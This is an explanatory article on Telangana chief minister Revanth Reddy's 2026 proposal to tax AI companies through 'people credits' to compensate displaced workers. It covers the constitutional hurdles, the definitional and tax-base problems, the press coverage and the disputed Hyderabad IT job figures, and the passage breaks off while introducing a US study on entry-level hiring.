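# Revanth Reddy's proposal to tax AI companies for lost jobs in Telangana

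## Telangana, its chief minister and the taxes at issue

On 27 March 2026, A. Revanth Reddy, chief minister of the Indian state of Telangana, told a Harvard Kennedy School symposium by video that his government would try to tax AI companies to compensate people who lose their jobs to the technology. Telangana has not enacted such a tax.

The companies would buy what Reddy calls "people credits", modelled on the carbon credits that polluters buy. According to The News Minute, his government was still considering the policy. He did not propose a rate, present a draft law or define an AI firm.

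### Who governs the state

Telangana is an inland state in southern India with about 38.5 million people. Most of its technology industry is in its capital, Hyderabad. Until June 2014, Telangana was part of Andhra Pradesh, its neighbour to the south and east.

India has a national government, usually called the Union government, and 28 states with their own elected legislatures. A chief minister runs a state roughly as a prime minister runs a country. The President of India appoints each state's formal head, the governor, on the Union government's advice. Under article 163 of the Constitution, reprinted in BNB Legal's *The Constitution of India Part VI*, a council of ministers led by the chief minister advises the governor, who has to follow the advice in most matters.

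Reddy, who is 57, won a local council seat as an independent in 2006, entered the legislature of undivided Andhra Pradesh the next year, and then joined the regional Telugu Desam Party. In 2017 he moved to the Indian National Congress. He lost his Assembly seat in 2018, won a seat in the national parliament in 2019 and took charge of Congress in Telangana in 2021. At the state election of late 2023 Congress won 64 of the Assembly's 119 seats, four more than it needed for a majority, and he became chief minister that December. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy Proposes People Credits Tax on AI Firms* described him as an alumnus of the Kennedy School, which connects him to his hosts of March 2026.

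Reddy's Congress party defeated the Bharat Rashtra Samithi, which had governed Telangana since the state was formed. That party's leader, K. Chandrashekar Rao, now leads the opposition in the Assembly. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the Hyderabad-based All India Majlis-e-Ittehadul Muslimeen also sit in opposition. The BJP heads the Union government, and Congress is in opposition nationally. Deccan Chronicle's *Welfare, Jobs and 'Telangana Rising' Mark 3 Years of Revanth Govt* (2026) reported that Reddy's government was completing its third year in early December 2026. The legislature's term is five years, so he has about two left to introduce a bill before the next election.

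A chief minister with a majority can assign portfolios, commission studies, and offer companies land or incentives without new legislation. Reddy has used these powers to court the industry he now talks of taxing. In August 2024 he addressed founders and chief executives of AI companies in Palo Alto, California, and gave his state the motto "The Future State", according to ThePrint's *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy proclaims state as 'The Future State'*. D. Sridhar Babu, the minister for information technology and industries, pitched the state to investors alongside him. Reddy kept the commercial taxes department for himself, and his deputy, Mallu Bhatti Vikramarka, has finance. A tax on AI companies would therefore need the agreement of ministers with different responsibilities, including Sridhar Babu, who works to attract those companies to the state.

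### From announcement to law

Taxing is harder than offering incentives because article 265 of the *Constitution of India* bars any government from levying or collecting a tax without the authority of a law. A promise made in a speech therefore does not oblige any company to pay.

Reddy's government would first have to draft a bill. Telangana's legislature has two houses, the directly elected Assembly and a smaller Legislative Council. Under article 207 of *The Constitution of India* (India Code), a tax bill needs the governor's recommendation before anyone can introduce it, and it cannot start in the Council. If the bill deals only with taxes and public money, the Assembly may ignore any changes the Council suggests. The government could therefore probably get the votes it needs if Congress members want the tax.

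After the legislature passes a bill, the governor can assent, withhold assent or reserve it for the President (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He cannot return a pure money bill to the legislature for reconsideration, but he can still reserve it, which leaves the decision to the central government in Delhi.

How long a governor may take to act on a bill became a national dispute in 2025. In April, two Supreme Court judges set deadlines for assent and treated bills stalled with the governor of Tamil Nadu as approved. The President then put questions to the Court, and in November five judges disagreed with the April ruling. They held that courts cannot treat a pending bill as approved, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Presidential Reference on Powers of the Governor and President*. *Timelines Can't Be Fixed For Governors/President For Bills' Assent* (Bakshi, 2025) reports that courts also cannot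 set deadlines, though after a prolonged delay they can tell a governor to decide. Telangana had sent counsel to the hearings, according to the Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2025).

According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, the opinion opens the way to a de facto Union veto over state laws. That may be too pessimistic, since a court can still intervene eventually. But the concern is a practical one for Telangana, whose ruling party opposes the Union government. The present governor, Shiv Pratap Shukla, took office on 10 March 2026, less than three weeks before the Harvard speech. There is no people credits bill, so it is not known how he would treat one.

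A quicker route is an ordinance, which a governor can issue while the legislature is not sitting and which has the force of an Act. It lapses six weeks after the legislature reassembles, so the government would need to get an Act passed by then. Either way, the Constitution divides taxes between the Union and the states, and a state can impose only those on its own list.

### Global capability centres and IT services

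Hyderabad's technology industry has two main kinds of employer. An IT services company, such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) or Infosys, does software and support work under contract for clients, many of them abroad. A global capability centre, or GCC, is an office in India that a multinational owns and runs to do its own software, finance, research or support work. A New York bank that needs fifty programmers can sign a contract with TCS, or it can open a GCC in Hyderabad and hire them itself. The programmers might do identical work in either case, but a different company would employ them and receive the tax bill.

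Salman (2026) reported in *New Telangana GCC policy to focus on AI, space, semiconductors* that the centres in Hyderabad draw on a workforce with experience in fields as varied as aerospace, life sciences, banking and hospitality. More of the centres now build products, whereas earlier ones mostly handled back-office tasks.

The city leans on both kinds of employer because they turn foreign companies' spending into local salaries, and the salaries in turn pay landlords, drivers, builders and shopkeepers. The state government's estimates put three indirect jobs beside every direct job in a GCC. I would not lean on that ratio:

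 it is exactly the same for the centres that opened in 2025-26 and for those the government hopes to attract next, which suggests a planning assumption and not a count.

State officials also regard GCCs as safer than traditional IT services, which automation is already disrupting. They may be right about the more inventive centres, but a GCC can buy the same AI tools as a contractor, and its parent company has the same reasons to use them. Telangana is rewriting its GCC policy to reserve incentives for companies in fields such as space, semiconductors and AI. Depending on how the government drafted a people credits law, the same company could qualify for the incentives and owe the tax.

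### Which companies are "AI firms"?

The day after the speech, people in the industry were worried and confused about the proposal, according to Telangana Today's *Revanth Reddy suggests 'people credits' tax on AI companies, draws industry concerns* (2026). Some confusion was inevitable because "AI firms" could mean at least four kinds of company.

The most obvious candidates for such a tax are AI developers, which build AI models and sell access to them. The best-known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American. A developer can earn money from customers in Hyderabad while employing few or no people there. Reddy's argument that companies with huge valuations owe something to the workers they displace fits developers best.

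An Indian IT services company is mostly an AI user. It buys access to another company's model and uses it to do work for clients, perhaps with fewer staff than before. A GCC is also an AI user, but it automates work for its parent company.

Another kind of company owns the data centres, the buildings full of computers on which models run. The Tata group plans a one-gigawatt data centre outside Hyderabad, costing 70,000 crore rupees (about 7.5 billion dollars), and Reddy welcomed the project for its blue-collar jobs, the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported. TCS belongs to the same group, so one group can own the computers and employ the programmers whose work they take over.

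Data centres are often owned by one company and used by another, and Indian tax policy already treats the two differently. India has granted a 21-year tax holiday to companies that use the services of Indian data centres, according to *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers* (Sangeetha G, 2026). If Telangana taxed these companies for their use of AI, it would take back part of the relief the Union government had given them.

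A single lost job can involve several of these companies. Suppose an American insurer's GCC in Hyderabad employs twelve people to check claims. The GCC pays an Indian IT company to automate some of the checking, and the IT company builds the system on a model from a developer in San Francisco. Over the next year, two of the twelve leave for other jobs, and the GCC does not replace them.

The GCC has dismissed nobody, but two openings that might have gone to new graduates no longer exist. This is still displacement, which includes both jobs lost and jobs never offered because a machine does the work. The state could tax the developer, whose model made the change possible, the IT company, which put the model to use, or the GCC, which decided not to hire. However, the GCC's savings probably went to its parent company in America, and the IT company, which looks like the easiest of the three for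 a state government to find, may well be shedding jobs of its own.

### Taxes, fees, bases and tokens

A tax is a compulsory payment into a government's general revenue, for which the payer gets nothing specific in return. In an Indian state, the money goes into the Consolidated Fund, the state's main account, and the government can spend it only with the legislature's approval. Money from a tax on AI companies would therefore reach displaced workers only if legislators also voted to spend it on them.

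A fee is a charge tied to a service or a specific purpose, such as a licence fee. A bill that provides only for licence or service fees is exempt from article 207's special procedure for tax bills. Calling Telangana's tax a fee would not necessarily exempt the bill, because Indian courts judge a charge by what it does rather than by its label.

Discussions of public money in India almost always use the lakh (100,000) and the crore (10 million). A lakh crore is therefore a trillion. Salman gives the state's estimate of a year's investment through new GCCs as 1.43 lakh crore rupees, which is 1.43 trillion rupees, or roughly 15 billion dollars.

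The tax base is what a government calculates a tax on, such as profit, revenue, wages or units of use. The rate is the share or amount it takes. India once charged a 5% levy on imported technology to pay for domestic research and development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI tax can fund safety net for workers displaced by automation*. In that case, the imported technology was the base and 5% was the rate.

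The choice of base can matter more than the rate. A company with revenue of 100 crore rupees and costs of 98 crore makes a profit of 2 crore. A 25% tax on profit would cost it 50 lakh, while a 2% tax on revenue would cost it 2 crore, its entire profit. J. B. Mohapatra, a former head of India's direct tax board, objected in the same Deccan Chronicle article that taxes on the revenue of global digital companies hit a company with thin margins, or with a loss, just as hard as a profitable one. The case for taxing revenue is that a multinational can shift profit to another country on paper more easily than it can shift sales.

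GCCs fit neither base well. A GCC usually has no outside customers, and its parent covers its costs, which are mostly salaries, and adds a small margin. A tax on a GCC's revenue would therefore be close to a tax on its payroll, and the bill would shrink as the GCC cut staff, the reverse of what Reddy wants.

Another possible tax base is the amount of AI processing, measured in tokens. A token is a small piece of text or data, often a word or part of a word, that an AI model processes. Developers commonly charge by the million tokens, so they already keep the count that a tax collector would need. A token tax would apply to the number of tokens sold or used. At a hypothetical rate of 10 rupees per million tokens, a company that used 500 crore tokens in a year would owe 50,000 rupees, whether those tokens had replaced a claims checker or helped one work faster.

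## The Harvard speech and what Telangana has done since

Reddy talked about AI and unemployment well before he proposed taxing AI companies for lost jobs. Opening an earlier AI summit in Hyderabad, he said a new technology brings hope along with "fear of job losses and disruption", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad Perfectly Ready to Be Future City*. His main worry then was that India, having missed past industrial revolutions, might miss this one too.

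He went further on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, a large conference hosted by the Union government. His speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote Address_Revanth Reddy_Chief Minister Telangana* (2026), was mostly a list of requests to the national government, including an AI "war room", a university, Indian-made chips and a ministry for AI. His fifth request was for a system to estimate how many jobs AI is destroying, which he said India could not delay any longer, along with heavy spending to retrain people who lose their jobs. He also asked for a national AI fund for start-ups. He did not suggest that AI companies should pay for any of these measures.

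Five weeks later he did suggest it, but none of the press reports includes a figure from him for jobs lost. A government would need the estimate he asked for in February to charge companies for each job lost or to work out how much compensation it will owe, though it could tax revenue or tokens without one.

In February Reddy also asked for a national AI council modelled on the GST Council, where Union and state ministers jointly set the rates of the goods and services tax (GST), India's main sales tax. Such a council might have helped with a tax on AI companies, because if it set a single tax for the whole country, no state could win investment by undercutting its neighbours. Reddy doesn't seem to have linked the council to the tax, and at Harvard he spoke only of what his own government would try to do.

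### The invitation

Reddy had just completed a leadership programme at Harvard's Kennedy School. The programme lasted five days according to Business Standard's *Telangana to explore AI tax to offset job losses* and six according to Devdiscourse's *Harvard Kennedy School invites Revanth Reddy for AI policy symposium*. The symposium's organisers invited him in person while he was on campus.

ThePrint's *CM Revanth Reddy invited to speak at Harvard Kennedy School AI Symposium* (2026) reported that the formal invitation was to a panel on AI as infrastructure, covering data centres, electricity, water and land. In the invitation, the organisers praised his plan for an "AI City" outside Hyderabad. So they had approached him as someone attracting the AI industry, and it was his own choice to talk about taxing it.

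Accounts differ on who those organisers were. The chief minister's office credited the Kennedy School's executive education arm, according to Rediff's *Revanth Reddy to Speak at Harvard AI Symposium Amid Budget Session* (2026). Harvard Kennedy School's event page (2026) describes a "student-led" symposium hosted by two student groups. The event page is probably right, since the school later interviewed the four students who ran the day. The school put attendance at about 200.

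Reddy's office said he would address the student conference in Massachusetts by video because Telangana's legislature was in its Budget session, though he had already raised the possibility of a video address in January. It is a little odd that he proposed the tax at the conference rather than in the legislature, since Indian governments normally announce new taxes during a Budget session and the legislators whose votes he would need were sitting in Hyderabad that week.

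### What he said

The state's information department announced the keynote in a short post on X, which Hyderabad News Hunt reproduced. The wording of the proposal is available only in newspaper reports, which differ slightly.

National Herald's *CM Reddy floats ‘people credits’ tax on AI firms for job losses* carries the most widely quoted version of Reddy's remarks, taken from the news agency PTI. He compared his plan to making polluters pay for carbon credits and said his government would "try to introduce laws so AI firms can be taxed for people credits". He then called it "only fair that our companies with trillions of dollars of valuation" should compensate society and the people who lose their jobs.

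Telangana Today quotes him as saying "we will make laws", and News Arena's *T’gana plans people credits tax on AI firms to offset job losses* (2026) has "we will introduce laws". Both are firmer than a promise to try, which commits him to little. The version with "try" is more likely to be accurate, because The News Minute also has it and the agency's version of the second sentence is clumsy in the way speech is. News Arena's version, with "massive valuations" in place of the trillions, reads as if an editor had tidied it.

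The reporters' summaries differ more than their quotations do. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana CM proposes ‘people credits’ tax on AI firms displacing jobs* described a levy for every job that automation displaces, though no such per-job levy appears in the quoted sentences. Deccan Chronicle wrote that highly valued AI companies would pay for the jobs their technologies displace. In The Hindu's *CM Revanth Reddy suggests ‘People’s Credits’ policy for AI companies* (2026), "large corporations" would have to compensate or support workers who lose their jobs to AI. NewsMeter's *AI a double-edged sword* (2026) described a contribution from "AI-driven companies".

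These reports describe different policies. If the GCC of the American insurer described earlier automates its claims checking and leaves two jobs unfilled, the developer in San Francisco would pay under Deccan Chronicle's version. Under The Hindu's, the insurer would probably pay, though it might avoid owing the state anything by finding other work for its staff. The Siasat Daily's version would charge someone for exactly two jobs, if the state could show that they weren't refilled because of AI. "AI-driven companies" could mean any of the businesses involved. Reddy may have had one of these schemes in mind, but it seems more likely that he hadn't chosen one.

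### What he left open

The closest Reddy came to saying who would pay was the remark about trillions of dollars. Taken literally, it would exempt every Indian company, including TCS and Infosys, since none is worth anywhere near a trillion dollars. The tax would apply to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not to a small start-up whose software replaced a thousand clerks. A company's valuation also depends on what investors expect it to earn around the world, which has little to do with how many people in Telangana the company has put out of work. Reddy was probably making a point about fairness rather than setting a threshold, in which case the proposal doesn't have one.

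He also did not say what would be taxed, and the phrase "taxed for people credits" is unclear because it mixes a tax with a credit. A company that buys a carbon credit, unlike one that pays a tax, gets a certificate it can often sell. If people credits were such certificates, somebody would have to issue them, and companies might earn them by hiring or retraining people. If they were only a name for a tax, companies could learn very little from the comparison with carbon credits about what they owed.

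Without a rate, it is hard to say whether the proposal is modest or drastic. If the state charged 1 lakh rupees (100,000) per lost job, an insurer that replaced two checkers would hardly notice. At 20 lakh rupees per job, the charge could wipe out the first year's savings from automation, and the insurer might keep the checkers. The lower charge would raise a little money for people who had lost their jobs, while the higher one would be an attempt to stop companies from cutting jobs. Reddy's talk of compensation suggests something closer to the lower charge.

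It is also unclear who would receive the money. Reddy spoke of compensating "people and society". Compensating individuals would require a list of names and some proof of what each person had lost. If the money went to society instead, it could fund colleges or the general budget, and a laid-off programmer might receive none of it.

Job losses across borders complicate this further. Software built in Hyderabad may displace clerks in Ohio, and a manager in New York may decide to close a team in Hyderabad. Telangana would presumably spend the money on its own residents, so if it taxed the Hyderabad company for the Ohio clerks' lost jobs, it would be charging for one group's losses and compensating another.

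The tax would also require someone to prove that AI caused each job loss. Companies rarely have a single reason for cutting staff, and one that owed money for each job lost to AI would have a strong incentive to blame weak demand or a lost contract. The worker would have an incentive to blame AI, but much less access to the company's records. Reddy is not reported to have said who would settle these disputes.

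### Fewer first jobs

Reddy said AI would change the work of doctors, lawyers, architects, film makers and writers "instead of replacing them", much as machines had changed manual work. But he warned that companies might hire fewer people at entry level while producing more. According to The News Minute, he presented this as a gain in productivity.

Both forecasts can be true. A law firm could change how its partners work by giving them AI tools for research and drafting, lay nobody off, and hire five graduates a year instead of twenty.

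That is a serious problem for the tax, though. No one can identify the fifteen graduates who have lost out, and none of them has a dismissal letter. If Telangana compensated only people who had lost jobs, it would pay nothing to the group that Reddy expected AI to hurt. It could reach them by spending the money on training or subsidised first jobs. In the same speech, Reddy announced a large retraining effort, with Harvard among the partners he hoped for, but the reports do not connect it to the tax.

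According to The Hindu, Reddy said the question for leaders like him was how governments could use AI to increase employment. His answer relied heavily on work that he thinks AI cannot do. He promised to expand tourism, green energy, electric vehicles and infrastructure, and to court manufacturers that want a second base outside China. This may well create jobs, but it is less clear that they would go to people who lose theirs to AI. A software tester with an engineering degree and a home loan might not take a job in a hotel or a battery plant, or be able to live on the pay.

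### Taxing the companies he invites

Reddy also sought investment at Harvard. His government is building Bharat Future City, a new town on the outskirts of Hyderabad, which is to include AI City, a district planned as a one-stop destination for GCCs that work on AI. He promised data centres that run on green energy and, according to NewsMeter, told investors to expect good returns. News Arena reported that he brought up people credits and invited investors again in a post on X after the speech.

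Governments routinely tax companies they want to attract. A company can budget for a known tax alongside rent and salaries and still decide that Hyderabad is worth it. But Reddy had proposed a tax with no rate, base or start date, so companies could not budget for it.

The proposal drew little published reaction. Telangana Today reported that industry experts feared the tax would deter investment. They said that many countries offer AI companies incentives, that Indian states compete hard for the same projects, and that companies might go elsewhere. They also doubted that a state could levy such a tax, which is a question of constitutional law. The paper did not name the experts or include a reply from the government, and none of the other coverage names a critic or a supporter.

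Telangana Today's publisher, Telangana Publications, also puts out Namasthe Telangana, a Telugu daily close to the opposition Bharat Rashtra Samithi. National Herald, which presented Telangana as one of the first Indian states to consider such a measure, has long-standing ties to Reddy's Congress party. Unnamed experts in a paper close to the opposition are weak evidence of what the industry thinks, though these ties don't make either report wrong.

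The experts' argument still deserves consideration, and its strength depends on what Telangana taxes. If the state taxed offices or payrolls, a company could avoid the tax by hiring in Bengaluru instead. If it taxed AI services sold to customers in Telangana, the company would owe the same amount wherever its offices were. But a sales tax would be much harder to collect from a developer with no staff in India.

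The tax's effect also depends on whether the company has already arrived. Suppose a GCC spends 100 crore rupees a year in Hyderabad and the tax costs it 50 lakh rupees, or half of one percent. The company would be foolish to break up an experienced team to save that. But a company choosing a site for its first 500 Indian employees has no such team, and if two cities look equally good, half a percent could decide between them. Telangana would then lose offices that would otherwise have opened there, which are about as hard to count as the graduates who are never hired.

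Investment continued after March. Sridhar Babu, the information technology minister, said in August that 40 global capability centres had come in a year, and large data centre projects went ahead over the summer. This shows only that the speech did not deter investors, who may have reasonably concluded that the tax wasn't coming.

### From June to December

A news search for "people credits" finds only reports of the March speech. Newspapers would almost certainly have reported a government bill, but they could have missed a committee of officials or a small budget item. Only the state's own orders and budget papers would show whether either exists. Three days after the speech, the Assembly passed a law that makes platform companies pay towards gig workers' welfare, but it does not cover people who lose their jobs to AI.

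Reddy's warnings grew stronger in the meantime. Lasania (2026), in *AI storm leaving millions of people unemployed*, reported that on 19 June he told students in a Hyderabad stadium that an "AI storm" was leaving millions of people unemployed. Dammala (2026), in *AI Storm Will Hit Lakhs Of Jobseekers*, reported him as saying that it could do so, which is a forecast and easier to defend. Both versions are much stronger than what he told a Harvard audience, which was that AI would change jobs instead of replacing them.

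Reddy offered the students two remedies, education and practical skills. The state had turned its industrial training institutes into advanced technology centres, set up a skills university and begun teaching German and Japanese so that young people could find work abroad. Some of this makes sense however AI affects jobs. But the state is using public money to prepare workers for AI, whereas in March Reddy had wanted AI companies to pay for its effects.

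Reddy had argued in March that the companies growing rich from AI owe compensation to the people it displaces, but his minister Sridhar Babu gave a different account of who is responsible. Speaking at the opening of an office in Hyderabad on 6 August, Babu said that AI might take jobs in a few areas, and that people could lose theirs if they lacked the right skills or if their companies did too little to retrain them. *Telangana Upskills Workforce for AI Era* (2026) quotes him as especially concerned about the many workers who mostly write code. If he is right, the remedy is for workers to learn new skills or for employers to do more to retrain them, and it is hard to see why the developer of the AI model should owe anything.

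Sridhar Babu added that the state had gained 150,000 high-value technology jobs in two and a half years, or about 60,000 a year. That figure covers only jobs created, so it doesn't show whether total employment grew. The estimate Reddy asked for in February would have supplied the number of jobs lost.

The next day Reddy met Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Union government, to discuss how the state could raise more money. They discussed using AI to collect existing taxes. Officials would use it to find gaps in GST payments, and Reddy insisted that this should not make life harder for businesses, according to Prokerala's *Telangana CM, economist Arvind Subramanian discuss AI-driven revenue strategy* (2026). Deccan Chronicle reported the same month that Hyderabad was to be a test bed for India's light-touch approach to AI regulation, under which national guidelines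 advise against heavy compliance burdens. A law requiring companies to account for every job they had cut or never filled would impose such a burden.

On 15 July Reddy attended the foundation-stone ceremony for an Amazon data centre in Future City, called it a catalyst for investment and asked the company to invest more, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Reddy Unveils Vision for ‘Future City’ at Amazon Data Centre Groundbreaking*. Amazon is one of the few companies worth trillions of dollars, so if he meant his Harvard remark literally, it is among those that should pay.

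In September, the state signed an agreement for the Tata project with HyperVault, an affiliate of TCS. Andhrajyothy reported that it is to be the largest AI data centre in India. It will cover more than 250 acres. Reddy promised the necessary permits and facilities and told the company to be ready to open on 2 June 2028, the anniversary of the state's founding.

The campus will bring about 7,000 jobs, including indirect ones, according to Andhrajyothy. For an investment of up to 70,000 crore rupees, that comes to as much as 10 crore rupees a job, or a little over a million dollars. Data centres cost a lot to build and equip, but they need few people once they are running. Reddy defended the project by arguing that AI was replacing everything except blue-collar jobs. By that reasoning, 7,000 jobs would do little for a city that depends on office work.

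By autumn the government was preparing for a large investor summit in Future City. GCCs were to be a main theme, and Japanese and West Asian companies were considering expanding in Hyderabad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *GCCS Set To Drive Invest Telangana Global Summit 2026* (2026). The state was also still rewriting its GCC policy. On 29 October Reddy promised to give investors full protection and remove any obstacles they faced, Andhrajyothy reported. The state's top civil servant, Sanjay Jaju, said the government would unveil new economic policies at the summit. Thirteen were planned, along with 51 industrial parks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Invest Telangana Summit to Put Hyderabad on Global Map* (2026).

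Reddy opened the summit on 7 December. He again assured investors that their money would be safe in Telangana and asked which of his government's policies they wanted changed, according to Prokerala's *Revanth Reddy invites investors to be part of 'Telangana Rising'* (2026).

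## Whether AI is costing Hyderabad technology jobs

Reddy's case for the tax assumes that AI is taking jobs. If that is happening in Telangana, it should show up first in Hyderabad's technology offices. The state's official count of technology jobs fell by about 7,000, out of more than nine lakh, in the latest year it covers. AI may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did, and the count is too rough to prove that the number of jobs fell at all.

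### The official figures

The state counts people who work in information technology (IT) and in IT-enabled services, such as call centres and back-office processing. It also reports IT exports, which are sales of this work to clients abroad. The newest figures, for the financial year that ended in March 2025, come from the planning department's annual Socio-Economic Outlook, according to News Arena's *T'gana IT exports touch ₹3.13 lakh cr amid services sector surge* (2026).

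News Arena (2024) took the 2023-24 figures from a government release. The figures for earlier years are in South First's *Telangana posts 31.44% growth in IT/ITeS exports in 2022-23* (2023), Telangana Today's *Telangana’s IT exports touch Rs 1.83 lakh crore for 2021-22* (2022) and an older Telangana Today article.

| Financial year | IT exports (lakh crore rupees) | IT jobs (lakh) | Change in jobs |
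|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 1.28 | 5.82 | +40,000 |
| 2020-21 | 1.46 | about 6.3 | about +47,000 |
| 2021-22 | 1.84 | 7.78 | about +149,000 |
| 2022-23 | 2.41 | 9.06 | +127,594 |
| 2023-24 | 2.68 | 9.46 | +40,285 |
| 2024-25 | 3.13 | 9.39 | about −7,000 |

The job count for 2020-21 is an estimate, worked backwards from the 23.7% growth that the IT department reported for the following year.

Hiring slowed most sharply in 2023-24, when the number of new jobs fell by more than two thirds, a drop that the IT minister, Sridhar Babu, glossed over in a speech, according to Telangana Today's *Alarming Decline*. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when that financial year began, and few companies could have handed much of their programming to AI by then, so something else probably ended the boom.

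The following year's figures look more like the effect of AI. Exports rose by 16.6% while jobs dipped slightly, so exports per job went from about 28 lakh rupees to 33 lakh, the biggest jump in the series. But exports per job would also rise if Hyderabad did less call-centre work and more well-paid engineering, as its newer GCCs do. A weaker rupee also raises the figure, because the same dollar contract converts into more rupees, but this effect was small because the rupee lost only about 2% against the dollar between the two years.

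### The dispute of March 2026

South First (2026) reported that the governor gave the figures of 3.13 lakh crore rupees in exports and 9.39 lakh jobs in his address to the legislature on 16 March 2026. The finance minister, Bhatti Vikramarka, repeated them in his budget speech on 20 March. The next day K. T. Rama Rao, working president of the opposition Bharat Rashtra Samithi and Telangana's IT minister until December 2023, said the government had admitted a decline twice in a week.

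According to ANI's *KTR slams Telangana govt over alleged decline of IT jobs in Hyderabad* (2026), Rama Rao said IT jobs had fallen from 9.46 lakh in 2023 to 9.39 lakh in 2026. He wondered whether the cause was AI or "just plain inefficient Congress administration". Reddy proposed his tax at Harvard six days later.

The Government of Telangana's *Budget Speech 2026-27* (2026) presents 9.39 lakh as an achievement, without giving its year or an earlier figure. The government had not admitted a fall; Rama Rao made the comparison himself. He calculated the difference correctly but gave the wrong years. The figure was 9.46 lakh in 2023-24 and 9.39 lakh in 2024-25.

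The fall took place over one year, not three, and that year ended before AI programming tools improved greatly in late 2025 and 2026. Neither number therefore includes any jobs Hyderabad may have lost because of those improved tools.

Rama Rao also raised the matter in the Assembly. According to Hyderabad Mail's *KTR Questions Drop in Hyderabad IT Jobs to 9 Lakh* (2026), he cited exports of 3.60 lakh crore rupees for 2023-24 and attributed the figure to the present IT minister, Sridhar Babu. That figure would mean exports had fallen as well, but the official figure for that year was 2.68 lakh crore. The state's target for 2025-26 was 3.6 lakh crore, so someone probably mistook the target for a result. Sridhar Babu replied that he would verify the details.

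A fall of 7,000 is less than 1% of the total, and other counts of the same workforce differ by far more than that. In February Rama Rao himself had cited Union government data putting Telangana's IT jobs at 10 lakh in 2023-24, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana records 299 per cent surge in IT exports* (2026). South First's opinion article *Why Telangana matters in India’s tech decade* (2026) gives more than 10.2 lakh for 2024-25 but cites no source. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Progress Card*, a progress report from Reddy's own government mentioned only 5.8 lakh, which looks like the 2019-20 number left in by mistake.

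By summer the two sides' claims were much further apart. In July Dasoju Sravan, a Bharat Rashtra Samithi member of the Legislative Council, claimed that nearly 1.2 lakh IT jobs had been lost under Congress, according to Telangana Today's *Dasoju Sravan accuses Congress of hurting Telangana’s IT sector* (2026). Three weeks later Sridhar Babu claimed a gain of 1.5 lakh jobs in two and a half years, but the official series supports neither claim.

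### The minister's 1.5 lakh jobs

If Sridhar Babu meant a net gain, Telangana would have had around 10.9 lakh technology jobs by August 2026. Since the count fell in 2024-25, nearly all of the growth would have had to come in the following 16 months. The state added almost 1.5 lakh jobs in 2021-22, but that was at the height of the pandemic boom, and Indian IT companies were hiring very little in 2025 and 2026.

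He may have been counting only the jobs created, or talking partly about the future. *Telangana Upskills Workforce for AI Era* describes the 1.5 lakh jobs as already created, but a report in Andhrajyothy the same day linked 1.5 lakh jobs to global capability centres (GCCs) and said that 150 new centres were due within 20 months.

That is exactly 1,000 jobs per centre. The state's other estimates use the same ratio: Salman reported 75,000 direct jobs from the 75 centres added in 2025-26, and a target of 1 lakh from the next 100. Real offices vary in size, so the number is probably the count of centres multiplied by 1,000, which would make it a poor guide to how many people the centres have actually hired.

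Still, the number of GCCs is growing. Telangana added more than 70 in 2024-25 and 75 the year after, which Salman described as the most of any Indian state, and it had more than 500 by September 2026. About 4 lakh people in Hyderabad had jobs linked to them. The workforce's growth rate is less clear. In March, Sridhar Babu had cited nearly 400 centres and just over three lakh employees. Hyderabad is unlikely to have gained 100 centres and nearly a lakh employees in six months, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a GCC.

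Hiring at new centres could hide job cuts elsewhere in the flat total. If each of the 70 centres that opened in 2024-25 hired 200 people in its first year, they added 14,000 jobs. For the total to fall by 7,000, other employers would have had to cut 21,000. Some of the people who left those jobs could have taken the new ones. When a programmer leaves TCS for an American bank's GCC and TCS doesn't replace her, the minister can count a new job and the opposition can count a lost one, though nobody is out of work.

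### What the large employers did

The big Indian IT services companies have large campuses in Hyderabad but rarely publish headcount by city, so the evidence on them is national. In July 2025 TCS said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce, mostly among middle and senior staff. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told the business site Moneycontrol that the cause was a skills mismatch, not productivity gains from AI.

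Headcount at major Indian IT companies continued to fall in 2026, dropping by 3%, according to data from the staffing firm Xpheno in the Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi (2026). If Hyderabad's technology workforce outside the GCCs, about 5 lakh people, shrank at the same rate, the city lost about 16,000 jobs. This is a rough guess, since Hyderabad's offices may have done better or worse than the rest of the country.

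Most of a decline like this can happen without layoffs. Indian IT companies routinely lose more than a tenth of their staff to resignations each year, so a company can shrink by 3% by not replacing everyone who leaves, and it never has to give a reason.

The American software company Oracle has a large development centre in Hyderabad. Its second round of layoffs in 2026 reportedly affected as many as 3,000 employees in India, with product engineering teams among the worst hit, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026). Oracle's worldwide workforce had already shrunk by about 21,000, or 13%, in the year to May.

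Oracle has also borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres for AI companies. If it dismisses an engineer to help pay for them, she has lost her job because of AI in one sense, but AI is not doing her work. The tax would have to exclude such dismissals from its definition of displacement, though the two would be hard to tell apart in the company's accounts.

The evidence on graduate hiring is mixed. In June 2026 the Malayalam daily Madhyamam (2026) reported a study that found technology hiring in India at a record low, with software engineers hit hardest. In August the Telugu daily Andhra Prabha (2026) reported that campus recruitment was picking up after a two-year slump, and attributed the recovery to AI. Both reports could be right, because companies recruit on campus for jobs that start many months later.

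Forecasters mostly expect the industry to stay about the same size. The rating agency Crisil predicted in July that revenue growth and net hiring would be muted this financial year and next (Sangeetha, 2026, *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*). In November Nasscom, the industry's trade association, described a shift in which companies can grow without hiring more people, the Telugu daily Suryaa (2026) reported. This may be the most useful statement for Reddy's case because it comes from the employers, but a trade association also wants investors to believe that its members can raise profits with AI.

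### The best studies are from abroad

The strongest evidence that AI reduces entry-level hiring comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering millions of workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared workers of different ages within them.

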